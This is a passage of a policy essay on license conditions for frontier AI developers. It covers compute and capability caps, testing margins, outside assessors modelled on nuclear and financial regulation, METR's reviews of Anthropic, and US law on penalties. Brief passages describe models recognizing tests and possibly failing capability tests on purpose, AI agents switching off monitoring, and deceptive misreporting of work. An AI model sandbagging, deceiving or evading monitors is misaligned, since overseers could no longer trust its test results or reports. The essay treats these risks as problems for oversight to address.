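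### Is compute the right thing to cap?

The best argument for capping compute is that a regulator can measure it before a model exists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that limits on a model's abilities would be better in principle. But by the time anyone can test a finished model, it may be too late to contain it. A developer's plans show roughly how much compute a run will use, and the total rises steadily during training, so inspectors can track it and stop the run before it passes the limit.

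A breach of the cap would also be easier to prove than an inadequate safeguard. If the logs recorded 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and the cap was lower, experts would have little to dispute.

The main objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Even the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5 because it put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP and a large amount of virology data could also be more dangerous than a translation model ten times its size.

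MIRI replies that compute tracks ability reasonably well, especially if research on better training methods is restricted. Its treaty would restrict that research worldwide, which a license condition on one company couldn't do. Belfield, who argues for regulating compute, likewise assumes that progress will keep depending largely on more computing power, and acknowledges that major efficiency gains would weaken the case. At tenfold a year, the gains are large enough to undermine a cap that stays in place for several years.

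These problems matter much less for a six-month cap. A short cap can keep a developer from training a much larger model while it repairs its security or proves that it has kept honest records. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly capped Boeing's aircraft production until the company improved its quality controls.

Even a short cap could cause a developer to miss a generation of models and permanently lose customers. The cap would also encourage the developer to work harder on efficiency, and anything it discovered would remain useful after the cap ended. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a company that concealed a training run than for one that skipped testing whether its model could help someone build biological weapons. The second company's model might be dangerous even if it was trained with far less compute than any plausible cap would allow, so the regulator would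 need to test what the model can do.

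## Capping capability

A capability cap bars a developer from training, using or releasing a model that scores above a set level on a specified test. Under this cap, the developer that skipped its biological weapons test could train models of any size, as long as none of them gave a novice more than a set amount of help in making a pathogen.

A cap on release alone would leave the developer free to use the model internally, and a cap on both release and use would still leave it holding weights that someone could steal. A cap on training is the strictest and the hardest to obey, because a developer learns what a model can do only by testing it after some of the training is done, and by then the model may already exceed the cap.

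### Test points and margins

A license condition can require tests at set points during training, as *Certified Safe* proposed for checking forecasts, and require training to stop at a capability level below the cap. The gap between that level and the cap has to cover how much the model could improve before the next test, plus the possible error in the test result.

Suppose the test has 100 tasks and the cap is 50. The developer tests the model after every tenth of its planned training compute. Earlier models improved by up to 8 points between tests, and a score may be off by 10 points either way. The stop line should be 50 − 8 − 10 = 32. If the model scores 30 on the fourth test, the developer can continue training. If it scores 38 on the fifth, the developer has to stop, and the model's real ability should still be no higher than 48.

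The calculation assumes that the new model improves no faster than earlier models did. If a score jumps by 15 points, the developer should test more often from then on.

Half-trained models also tend to do badly on tests because they haven't yet learned to follow instructions well, so the developer should put a copy of each checkpoint through a short round of post-training before testing it. The developer should test again before release, and whenever it gives the model new tools or much more compute per task, since either can raise the model's ability without changing its weights.

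A condition along these lines might read:

> The licensee must test each model after every tenth of its planned training compute, and again before any use or release. If a model solves 32 or more of the 100 tasks, the licensee must stop training it within one hour, allow only staff who are securing or testing it to access its weights, and report the score to the regulator within 24 hours. The licensee must not resume training or use the model for any other purpose until the regulator agrees in writing.

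Under this draft, a developer breaches the condition by skipping a test, rigging it, or carrying on after a high score, but not by getting the high score itself. If the score were a breach, the developers that tested most carefully would run the greatest risk of a penalty.

After a stop, the regulator could allow training to continue under tighter security, or have the developer retrain the model to remove the ability and then retest it. The retest should include an attempt to restore the ability with a little fine-tuning, because retraining sometimes only hides it.

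### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

A regulator might want to copy capability thresholds from developers' safety frameworks into a license, but their wording could be disputed. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework put a model in its "High" category for biology if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model would reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement if it helped OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. Lawyers could dispute what counts as "meaningful" help, and the self-improvement threshold, though it includes numbers, depends on what counts as a generation.

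Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases it as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

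Estimates of the speedup from AI are still unsettled. In a public report in August, Anthropic put it at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

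METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a stock-market filing that became public around the start of November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

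A threshold this ambiguous can still be useful inside a company, where managers can choose to be cautious, but it is too vague to support a fine. The regulator would have to name the index that measures progress, state the baseline rate as a number in the license condition, set dates for each measurement, and have someone other than the developer decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

### The "precursor" list

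The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows how hard it is to write such limits into law. Besides superintelligence itself, it would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics, and a system with any one would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, according to a November 2026 essay in Reason. The first is the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to deceive humans.

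The Reason essay objects that the list already covers models in use. The sponsors said when they introduced the bill that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. The main ban may have the same problem, because the summary by Sanders and Casar counts a system as superintelligent if it can match human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI about as capable as a person.

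The sponsors seem to want a broad bill. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that companies are already losing control of their systems, and cites the summer's break-ins by AI agents. It also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. A broad ban that applies at early signs of superintelligence also leaves some room for error, whereas a law that waits for proof may come too late to be of any use.

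This is a reasonable way to draft a law meant to stop most frontier development, but it doesn't work for a license condition, which has to let the developer keep operating and tell it where to stop. The ban on possession is a particular problem because a developer that found one of the traits in its own tests would already possess an illegal system. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so the developer's lawyers might advise it not to test thoroughly.

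Five of the traits could be rewritten roughly as follows. The numbers are only examples.

| Trait | Problem with the wording | A version that a test could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Ordinary coding assistants automate some research | The model completes over half of a set of week-long research projects without human help |
| Getting around restrictions to hack computers | Defenders use the same skill to find weaknesses | The model breaks into more than 3 of 20 well-defended test networks on a fixed budget |
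| "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A textbook gives some uplift too | Novices with the model get twice as many planning steps right as novices with a search engine |
| Deceiving humans | Any model that can bluff at poker has this capacity | The model misreports its own work in more than 1 of 1,000 test tasks |
| Modifying its own functions | An agent that edits its saved instructions arguably does this | The model changes its own weights or filters without permission in any test |

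The last two versions limit a model's behavior rather than its capabilities. A developer probably can't remove the capacity to deceive from a model that understands people well enough to be useful, but it can reduce how often the model lies to its users.

### Measuring the speed of AI research

The speed of research, the first trait on the list, is the hardest to cap because it depends on the whole company, including its staff, its chips and how it uses its models. A hacking test, by contrast, measures a single model.

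METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough public attempt by an outside group to measure the acceleration of AI R&D. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

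The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale to compare models released years apart. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than the others. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

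METR also had to work out how much of the change was due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help its competitors.

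Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. A regulator that tested only released models could therefore miss an acceleration that the company's staff could see.

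A condition also has to define speed. Cotra shows that two measures of the same company's speed can differ widely. A model's overall capability depends on training compute and on methods, so if compute grows at its usual rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as usual to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips doesn't change, progress on methods rises with the square root of labor. Doubling the overall pace then requires labor to become 4 to 9 times as productive (2² to 3²).

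Cotra raises this to about 10, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. The estimate is very uncertain, but it means a company could be well under a cap of "five times" on overall progress and far over the same cap on researchers' productivity.

### Could a license condition use the estimate?

Suppose a condition barred a developer from improving its models more than twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The confidence interval on METR's figures runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the figures couldn't prove either a breach or compliance, and the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof.

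If research really is going twice as fast, waiting six more months for better data would allow a year's worth of progress at the old rate. It also isn't obvious what the developer should do when it reaches the limit. It can stop training a model, but it can't directly stop a rate of progress, so the condition would have to specify what to cut, such as the number of AI agents working on research or the computing power they use.

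For these reasons, an estimate like METR's would work better as a trigger for other duties than as a cap. If the best estimate went above 1.5, for example, the developer might have to report its internal test scores every month, strengthen the security of its weights and get approval before giving agents more research compute. Imposing those duties by mistake would harm the developer much less than halting its research would. A licensing regulator could also demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted, though it might have to keep that evidence from the public for the same commercial reasons.

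### Why tests mislead

A benchmark saturates when models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer show improvement. If one model solves 97 of 100 tasks and the next solves 99, the second might be slightly better or enormously better. In November 2025, all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, according to a comment by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, reposted by wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong. Benzinga (2026) reports that nine months later, Anthropic said its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate and it was less confident that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The problem is continuing. In November 2026, METR staff published a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

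A regulator should therefore put the stop line near the middle of a test's range and replace the test before models reach the top. To keep the cap at the same level on the new test, it would need to run several models on both tests.

When task-based tests stop being useful, developers fall back on surveys and activity counts, which disagree widely.

| Measure of AI's effect at Anthropic | Figure | Main weakness |
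|---|---|---|
| Staff survey on Claude Mythos | 4× productivity | People tend to overestimate their own gains |
| An outside researcher's estimate of the true gain | 1.6× productivity | A personal judgment |
| Code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8× | Counts quantity, not quality |

The first two figures come from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The third comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) calculated that eightfold code output would still imply that researchers get more than twice as much done, if the code is as good as before. Under one standard economic model, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the gain would be the square root of 8, or about 2.8. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's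 staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. A developer free to choose its own measure could probably find one that kept it under a cap.

Test results also depend on how much effort the tester makes. Suppose a model solves a hacking problem in 20 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, a tester who allows ten and can tell when one succeeds will get a solution about 89 percent of the time. Criminals can try as often as they can afford, so a score from one attempt understates the danger. The condition should specify the number of attempts, the tools and the budget, and each should at least match what a serious attacker would have.

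A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. METR's *Notes* describes a November 2026 project in which AI agents explored 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves well, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that an environment looked fake. A model that recognizes a capability test could deliberately fail it, though this finding doesn't show that models do so. A tester can check for deliberate failure by training a copy of the model on similar tasks. If the copy's score rises sharply after very little training, the model probably already had the ability.

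### False passes and false stops

Suppose the 100-task test has a cap of 50 and, for simplicity, no margin. One model can solve 55 tasks with the best tools but solves only 45 because the tester uses basic ones, which is a false pass. Another model has a true success rate of 46 percent but solves 52 tasks by luck, which is a false stop. The second model would score above 50 by chance about 18 percent of the time. A test with 400 tasks would cut that to about 5 percent, but it wouldn't prevent the false pass, because basic tools would still hold down the first model's score.

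Lowering the stop line prevents some false passes but causes more false stops. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 test results, and in 10 of them the model is over the cap. With a high stop line, 3 of those 10 pass, and the developer wrongly stops 9 of the other 90. With a lower line, only 1 passes, but the developer wrongly stops 18. If each false stop costs $20 million in delay, the 9 extra ones cost $180 million, or $90 million for each false pass prevented. A false pass with a 10 percent chance of contributing to a billion-dollar disaster has an expected cost of $100 million, which is slightly more than the cost of preventing it, so the lower line would be worth it. If the disaster could be a pandemic, the benefit would be much larger than the cost.

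While a cap is in force, the developer should stop if it is unclear whether it needs to. It has already broken a rule, knows its model better than anyone else does, and can reduce the doubt by paying for more test tasks and better tools. The regulator should have to rule within, say, 14 days of receiving a retest, so that an unnecessary stop doesn't last for months. When the regulator wants to impose a fine, doubt should count in the developer's favor. An uncertain score can justify a two-week pause, but it is weak evidence that the developer did anything wrong.

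## Requiring outside testing

A score on a capability test depends partly on how hard the tester tries, so a regulator may not want to leave testing to a developer that has already broken the rules. The regulator can add a license condition that requires the developer to use outside testers.

In a routine outside audit, the company usually picks the auditor, agrees on what to examine and gets the report first. When a regulator imposes outside testing, it sets the scope and receives the results. It can also forbid the company to release a product or restart a plant until the regulator has read the results.

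After the developer released a model without its biological weapons test, a routine auditor might discover some months later that it had departed from its testing policy. If the regulator imposed a test, it could have outside biologists spend three weeks trying to get the model to give instructions for making a pathogen.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, employees at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had long been leaking through small cracks and had corroded the steel. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, concluded that its managers had focused on production and done the minimum the rules required. The reactor was already down for refueling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recorded in a confirmatory action letter that FirstEnergy would need the NRC's approval to restart it.

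FirstEnergy then carried out a long series of self-assessments. On November 23, 2003, it told the NRC that the plant was ready apart from a few well-defined jobs. In December, NRC inspectors found faults that the company had missed. Other problems with equipment and operations also came to light, and the NRC postponed the restart meeting. By then, the company's poor ability to assess itself was one of its main weaknesses, which another self-assessment was unlikely to fix.

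The NRC's order of March 8, 2004 therefore required outside organizations to assess the plant's operations, engineering, safety culture, and program for finding and correcting faults every year for five years. Ninety days before each assessment, FirstEnergy had to tell the NRC who the assessors were, what their qualifications were, and what they planned to examine. The order didn't require the NRC to approve the assessors, but the notice gave the agency time to object to a weak team or a shallow plan. Within 45 days after each assessment, FirstEnergy had to send the NRC all the results and its plans for addressing them.

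FirstEnergy consented on February 26, but it had little choice. In a letter that day, the NRC told the company that it would issue the order even without consent, and that the reactor could not restart unless the conditions were in force. The NRC (2004) lifted its restriction the day it issued the order, so the plant could run while the assessors worked.

The reports reached the NRC through the company. A plant vice president forwarded one in December 2004 (Bezilla, 2004, *Submittal of Independent Assessment Report of the Engineering Program Effectiveness*). This arrangement could give a company time to press its assessors for softer wording before the regulator sees anything.

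From 2004 through 2009, the NRC reviewed 20 of these assessments and checked the assessors' credentials, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That matches four subjects a year for five years. It is hard to tell how much the assessments improved safety, because the NRC was also doing its own inspections.

### Millstone

The NRC used outside reviewers differently at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where all three reactors were out of service by the summer of 1996. On August 14, it ordered the operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, to have independent engineers verify that the company's programs for correcting design and management problems had worked. The NRC had to approve the team's qualifications and its independence from the company (NRC, 1996).

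On October 24, the NRC issued a second order, *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), about the treatment of employees who raised safety concerns. An NRC team had blamed the continuing problems mainly on management failures and the work environment. The company had to write a plan for handling safety concerns without retaliation and hire an outside party to oversee how it carried out the plan.

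Neither order had a fixed term like the five years at Davis-Besse. According to a State of Connecticut council, the company had to complete the engineering review before it could restart the reactors. The NRC built both orders into its restart plan for each unit (NRC, 1999). Unit 3 restarted in the summer of 1998 and Unit 2 the following spring, more than three years after it had shut down. The company permanently closed Unit 1. By January 1999, NRC staff were advising the commissioners on whether to end the second order (Travers, 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*).

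A company that can't sell electricity until reviewers finish has a very strong reason to cooperate with them. It also has a strong reason to want reviewers who are easy to satisfy, so the NRC's power to reject the review team was important.

An AI regulator could use both approaches. For the skipped biology test, it could hold back the next release, as at Millstone. If a developer's own safety reviews keep missing problems, it could require several years of assessments while the developer keeps operating. But the yearly schedule at Davis-Besse would be too slow, because a developer may release several models in a year. The regulator should tie each assessment to a new model instead.

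### Skilled-person reviews in the UK

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the FCA can commission an outside expert, called a skilled person, to examine a firm. It doesn't need to find a breach first. The FCA sets the scope of the review and the firm pays.

The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes two ways to appoint the expert. The firm can propose someone and sign the contract once the FCA approves, or the FCA can hire the expert directly, sometimes after a tender in which it checks for conflicts of interest.

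The FCA commissioned 31 reviews in the year to March 2026, 12 of them about financial crime. The firm under review appointed the expert in 26 cases, and the FCA did so in five. Eleven companies carried out all 31 reviews. Between April and June 2026, the FCA commissioned eight more and left the appointment to the firm each time.

The 19 reviews that finished in the year to March cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. Three of them were in insurance and cost about £625,000 in total, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026), so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million. A leading AI developer could easily afford that, but it would lose far more if a review delayed a major release by a month.

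The FCA can use a skilled-person review to work out what restriction to seek, as it did with an outside review of the firm with weak crime controls, though the review itself doesn't restrict the firm. An AI regulator could likewise begin with a review when it knows something is wrong but not how to correct it.

### Independent verification organizations

The U.S. House's July text of the FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside review. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had substantially complied with their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough. A developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework, but it should fail the second review.

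The standard for that review is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That leaves a lot to judgment, since an assessor who expected a model to speed up cancer research might accept a risk that another would reject.

To get a license, an organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its work. The plan would cover its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would check that developers had corrected faults, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to revoke the license if, for example, the organization lost its independence or new technology made its methods obsolete.

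An organization would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives assessors a good reason to look hard for faults, but it might also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. They would have little to fear from lawsuits over a catastrophe, because the bill allows those only for willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone.

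The developer would have to give the organization timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules, such as requiring reviewers to work on its premises, if the rules were narrowly designed to protect its secrets. The reviewers would have to describe any significant limit on their access in their report.

Reports would be due at least every six months and would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Suppose one arrives on March 1 and recommends that the developer repair a monitoring system that AI agents can switch off. The developer has 14 days, until March 15, to explain in writing what it will do. The organization then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. By March 31, the developer must send the Under Secretary its own report, which includes the opinion.

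If new information undermines an earlier finding, the organization must report it within seven days. If the organization concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order.

These duties apply whether or not a developer has broken any rules. Section 5(h), which lets the Under Secretary demand an extra assessment at any time, could serve as an escalation step. The Under Secretary could also use it to reproduce or validate earlier findings. It allows the Under Secretary to require "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report, without saying that it must be the one the developer normally uses, so an official who doubted a favorable report could probably have a second organization repeat the tests.

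The Under Secretary could respond to the skipped biology test by ordering an assessment, on the ground that the new model had significantly changed the risk. But the developer could keep selling the model during the assessment and release another before it ended. The bill would also need to let the Under Secretary block releases until the report arrived. Section 5(h) would then work much like the first Millstone order.

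### Who chooses, who pays and who reads the report

An assessor that hopes for another contract next year has a reason to judge the client leniently. A regulator can reduce this pressure by controlling the assessor's appointment, payment or report.

| Review | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who gets the full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | The company, after notifying the NRC | The company | The NRC, through the company |
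| Section 166 | The firm with the FCA's approval, or the FCA | The firm | The FCA |
| FRONTIER Act yearly audit | The developer | The developer | The developer, and possibly the government |
| FRONTIER Act verification | The developer, from licensed organizations | Probably the developer | The developer and the government at the same time |
| METR's 2026 study of research speed at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR by agreement | METR took no payment | Anthropic and METR |

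The FRONTIER Act bars a developer and its yearly auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. It leaves the equivalent rules for verification organizations to later regulations. Neither approach removes the assessor's hope of repeat business. The regulator could remove it by choosing the assessor itself, collecting a fixed fee from the developer and rotating the work among assessors.

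The bill is inconsistent about whether officials receive the full yearly audit. One clause gives them a redacted copy, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full version. The rules for verification organizations are clearer: developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the public version, but officials can see everything and decide whether a redaction is excessive. Some redactions from the public version are necessary because a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals, but there is no similar reason to withhold that account from the regulator.

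### What METR could establish about Anthropic

Outside testing depends heavily on the terms of access, as METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither.

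They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Knowing the reason for the low risk estimate is useful to a regulator, because an argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model.

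The internal report contained examples missing from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they couldn't check the underlying evidence themselves. If a company reports that its monitors catch 95 percent of bad behavior in tests, a reviewer with only the report can question whether that is enough but can't rerun the tests.

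METR had more access for the study of research speed it published in November. It could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence they weren't seeing. Even with this access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

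On October 15, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff company computers, office space and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to embed outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

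In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that its ties to Anthropic are too close, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. An accountant with a close personal relationship to the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

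Gyges is right that invited evaluators lack the authority of bank supervisors, since the company can ask them to leave. A license condition would fix this. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to judge. METR's reviews have been quite critical, and in May it found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But reviewers with social ties to the company might soften a finding without noticing, and a regulator could reduce that risk by using a second group that has none.

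### The White House deadline and the supply of testers

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by December 31 "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to form internal safety teams by that date, to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the same January date.

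In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) points out that the labs' promises to hire auditors are voluntary and that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow audit. The timetable also doesn't tie releases to the audit's result, so the arrangement is much closer to a routine audit than to a condition imposed after a breach.

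The companies had four weeks to find auditors, and there are probably too few good ones. METR's study of research speed took roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. Repeating it twice a year at all six companies would take about seven full-time staff. That is manageable, but the study covered only one question. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires biologists, and checking whether thieves could steal its weights requires security specialists.

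The FRONTIER Act's drafters apparently shared this worry. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many verification organizations exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Very large developers would have to hire one within a year of the government first licensing an organization with room for clients. If the bill became law in January 2027 and officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers could probably wait until mid-2028 to hire one.

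Hiring inexperienced testers to make up for the shortage of qualified ones would be risky, since the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed all began in an outside partner's test environments. Until more organizations are qualified, government staff could do some of the urgent testing, as the Commerce Department's testers did with Anthropic's new classifier in June 2026.

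## Remedial and punitive conditions, and the process each requires

A regulator may want to stop a developer from releasing a model while outside specialists or government staff test it. The developer would then lose sales before anyone had ruled on whether it broke the law. If the restriction is remedial, meaning it aims to end a present risk, the regulator can often impose it before such a ruling. If the restriction is punitive, meaning it aims to punish a past act, the developer can usually contest it before it takes effect.

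A health inspector who finds rats in a restaurant kitchen can close it that afternoon and hear the owner's objections the next week, because waiting for a hearing would put customers at risk. If the inspector wants to fine the owner $20,000 for an infestation last year, the hearing can come first, because the delay endangers nobody. A 60-day closure is harder to classify if the exterminator finished on day five. Regulators tend to describe such measures as protection and companies describe them as punishment, so courts have had to develop tests to distinguish the two.

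### How US courts recognize a penalty

Patricia Johnson managed a Beverly Hills branch of the brokerage firm PaineWebber, where an employee allegedly stole more than $114,000 from customers in 1987 and 1988. In October 1993, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Johnson with failing to supervise the employee, and it later suspended her from supervisory work for six months. A federal statute gives agencies five years to start proceedings for a "civil fine, penalty, or forfeiture", and the SEC had taken longer. It argued that the limit didn't apply because the suspension was meant to protect the public.

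Writing for a federal appeals court in *Patricia A. Johnson, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent*, Wald (1996) rejected this argument. The court defined a penalty as punishment that is imposed for unlawful conduct and goes beyond remedying the damage to the people harmed. The test is objective, so a sanction isn't a penalty just because it hurts the person sanctioned, though the severity of its consequences counts. Johnson's suspension returned no money to customers and would stay on her public record.

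The SEC's biggest problem was that it couldn't cite any evidence that Johnson was currently unfit to supervise, despite two days of hearings with three witnesses and 22 exhibits. In its order, the SEC justified the suspension in a single paragraph about her past failures. Wald wrote that the suspension would have looked less like punishment if the SEC had focused on Johnson's current competence or the risk she posed to the public.

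An AI regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose it caps a developer's training compute for six months because the developer secretly trained a model in March. The cap looks like punishment for the March offense. It would address a current problem if the regulator instead explained that inspectors still can't match the developer's training records to its chip logs, and that the cap will last until they can.

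The US Supreme Court's *Kokesh v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2017) concerned the same five-year limit. A lower court had ordered Charles Kokesh, an investment adviser, to give up $34.9 million, $29.9 million of it for violations outside the limit. The justices asked whether the wrong was done to the public or to an individual, and whether the order was meant to punish and deter or to compensate victims. They unanimously held that the order was a penalty, treating deterrence as an inherently punitive aim. They also held that an order can be a penalty even if it compensates some victims.

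A regulator that imposes a condition partly to "send a message" to other AI companies therefore gives the developer's lawyers an argument that the condition is punitive. The NRC increased its fine for the late Indian Point sirens tenfold to send a message to others, which was a good reason for a larger fine but would have been a bad reason to give for a license condition.

Both cases decided only whether the five-year limit applied. Wald noted that in constitutional cases, courts had treated disbarring a lawyer or excluding someone from an industry as remedial when the aim was to protect the public. An order to surrender profits can also be a penalty under the statute of limitations but an equitable remedy when a court decides whether it has the power to grant it. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held that making a penny-stock trader, Ongkaruck Sripetch, give up illegal profits was an equitable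 remedy, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026). The SEC could seek $4.1 million without showing that Sripetch's victims had suffered a measurable loss.

An AI regulator would rarely wait five years to act, so the time limit will seldom matter. The cases are more useful for showing what evidence the regulator should collect before it calls a restriction protective.

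### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in lawsuits of the kind that English common-law courts used to hear. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC couldn't impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own in-house judges. The Court gave the most weight to the remedy, because civil penalties are designed to punish. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the ruling might call into question more than 200 statutes under which agencies impose penalties.

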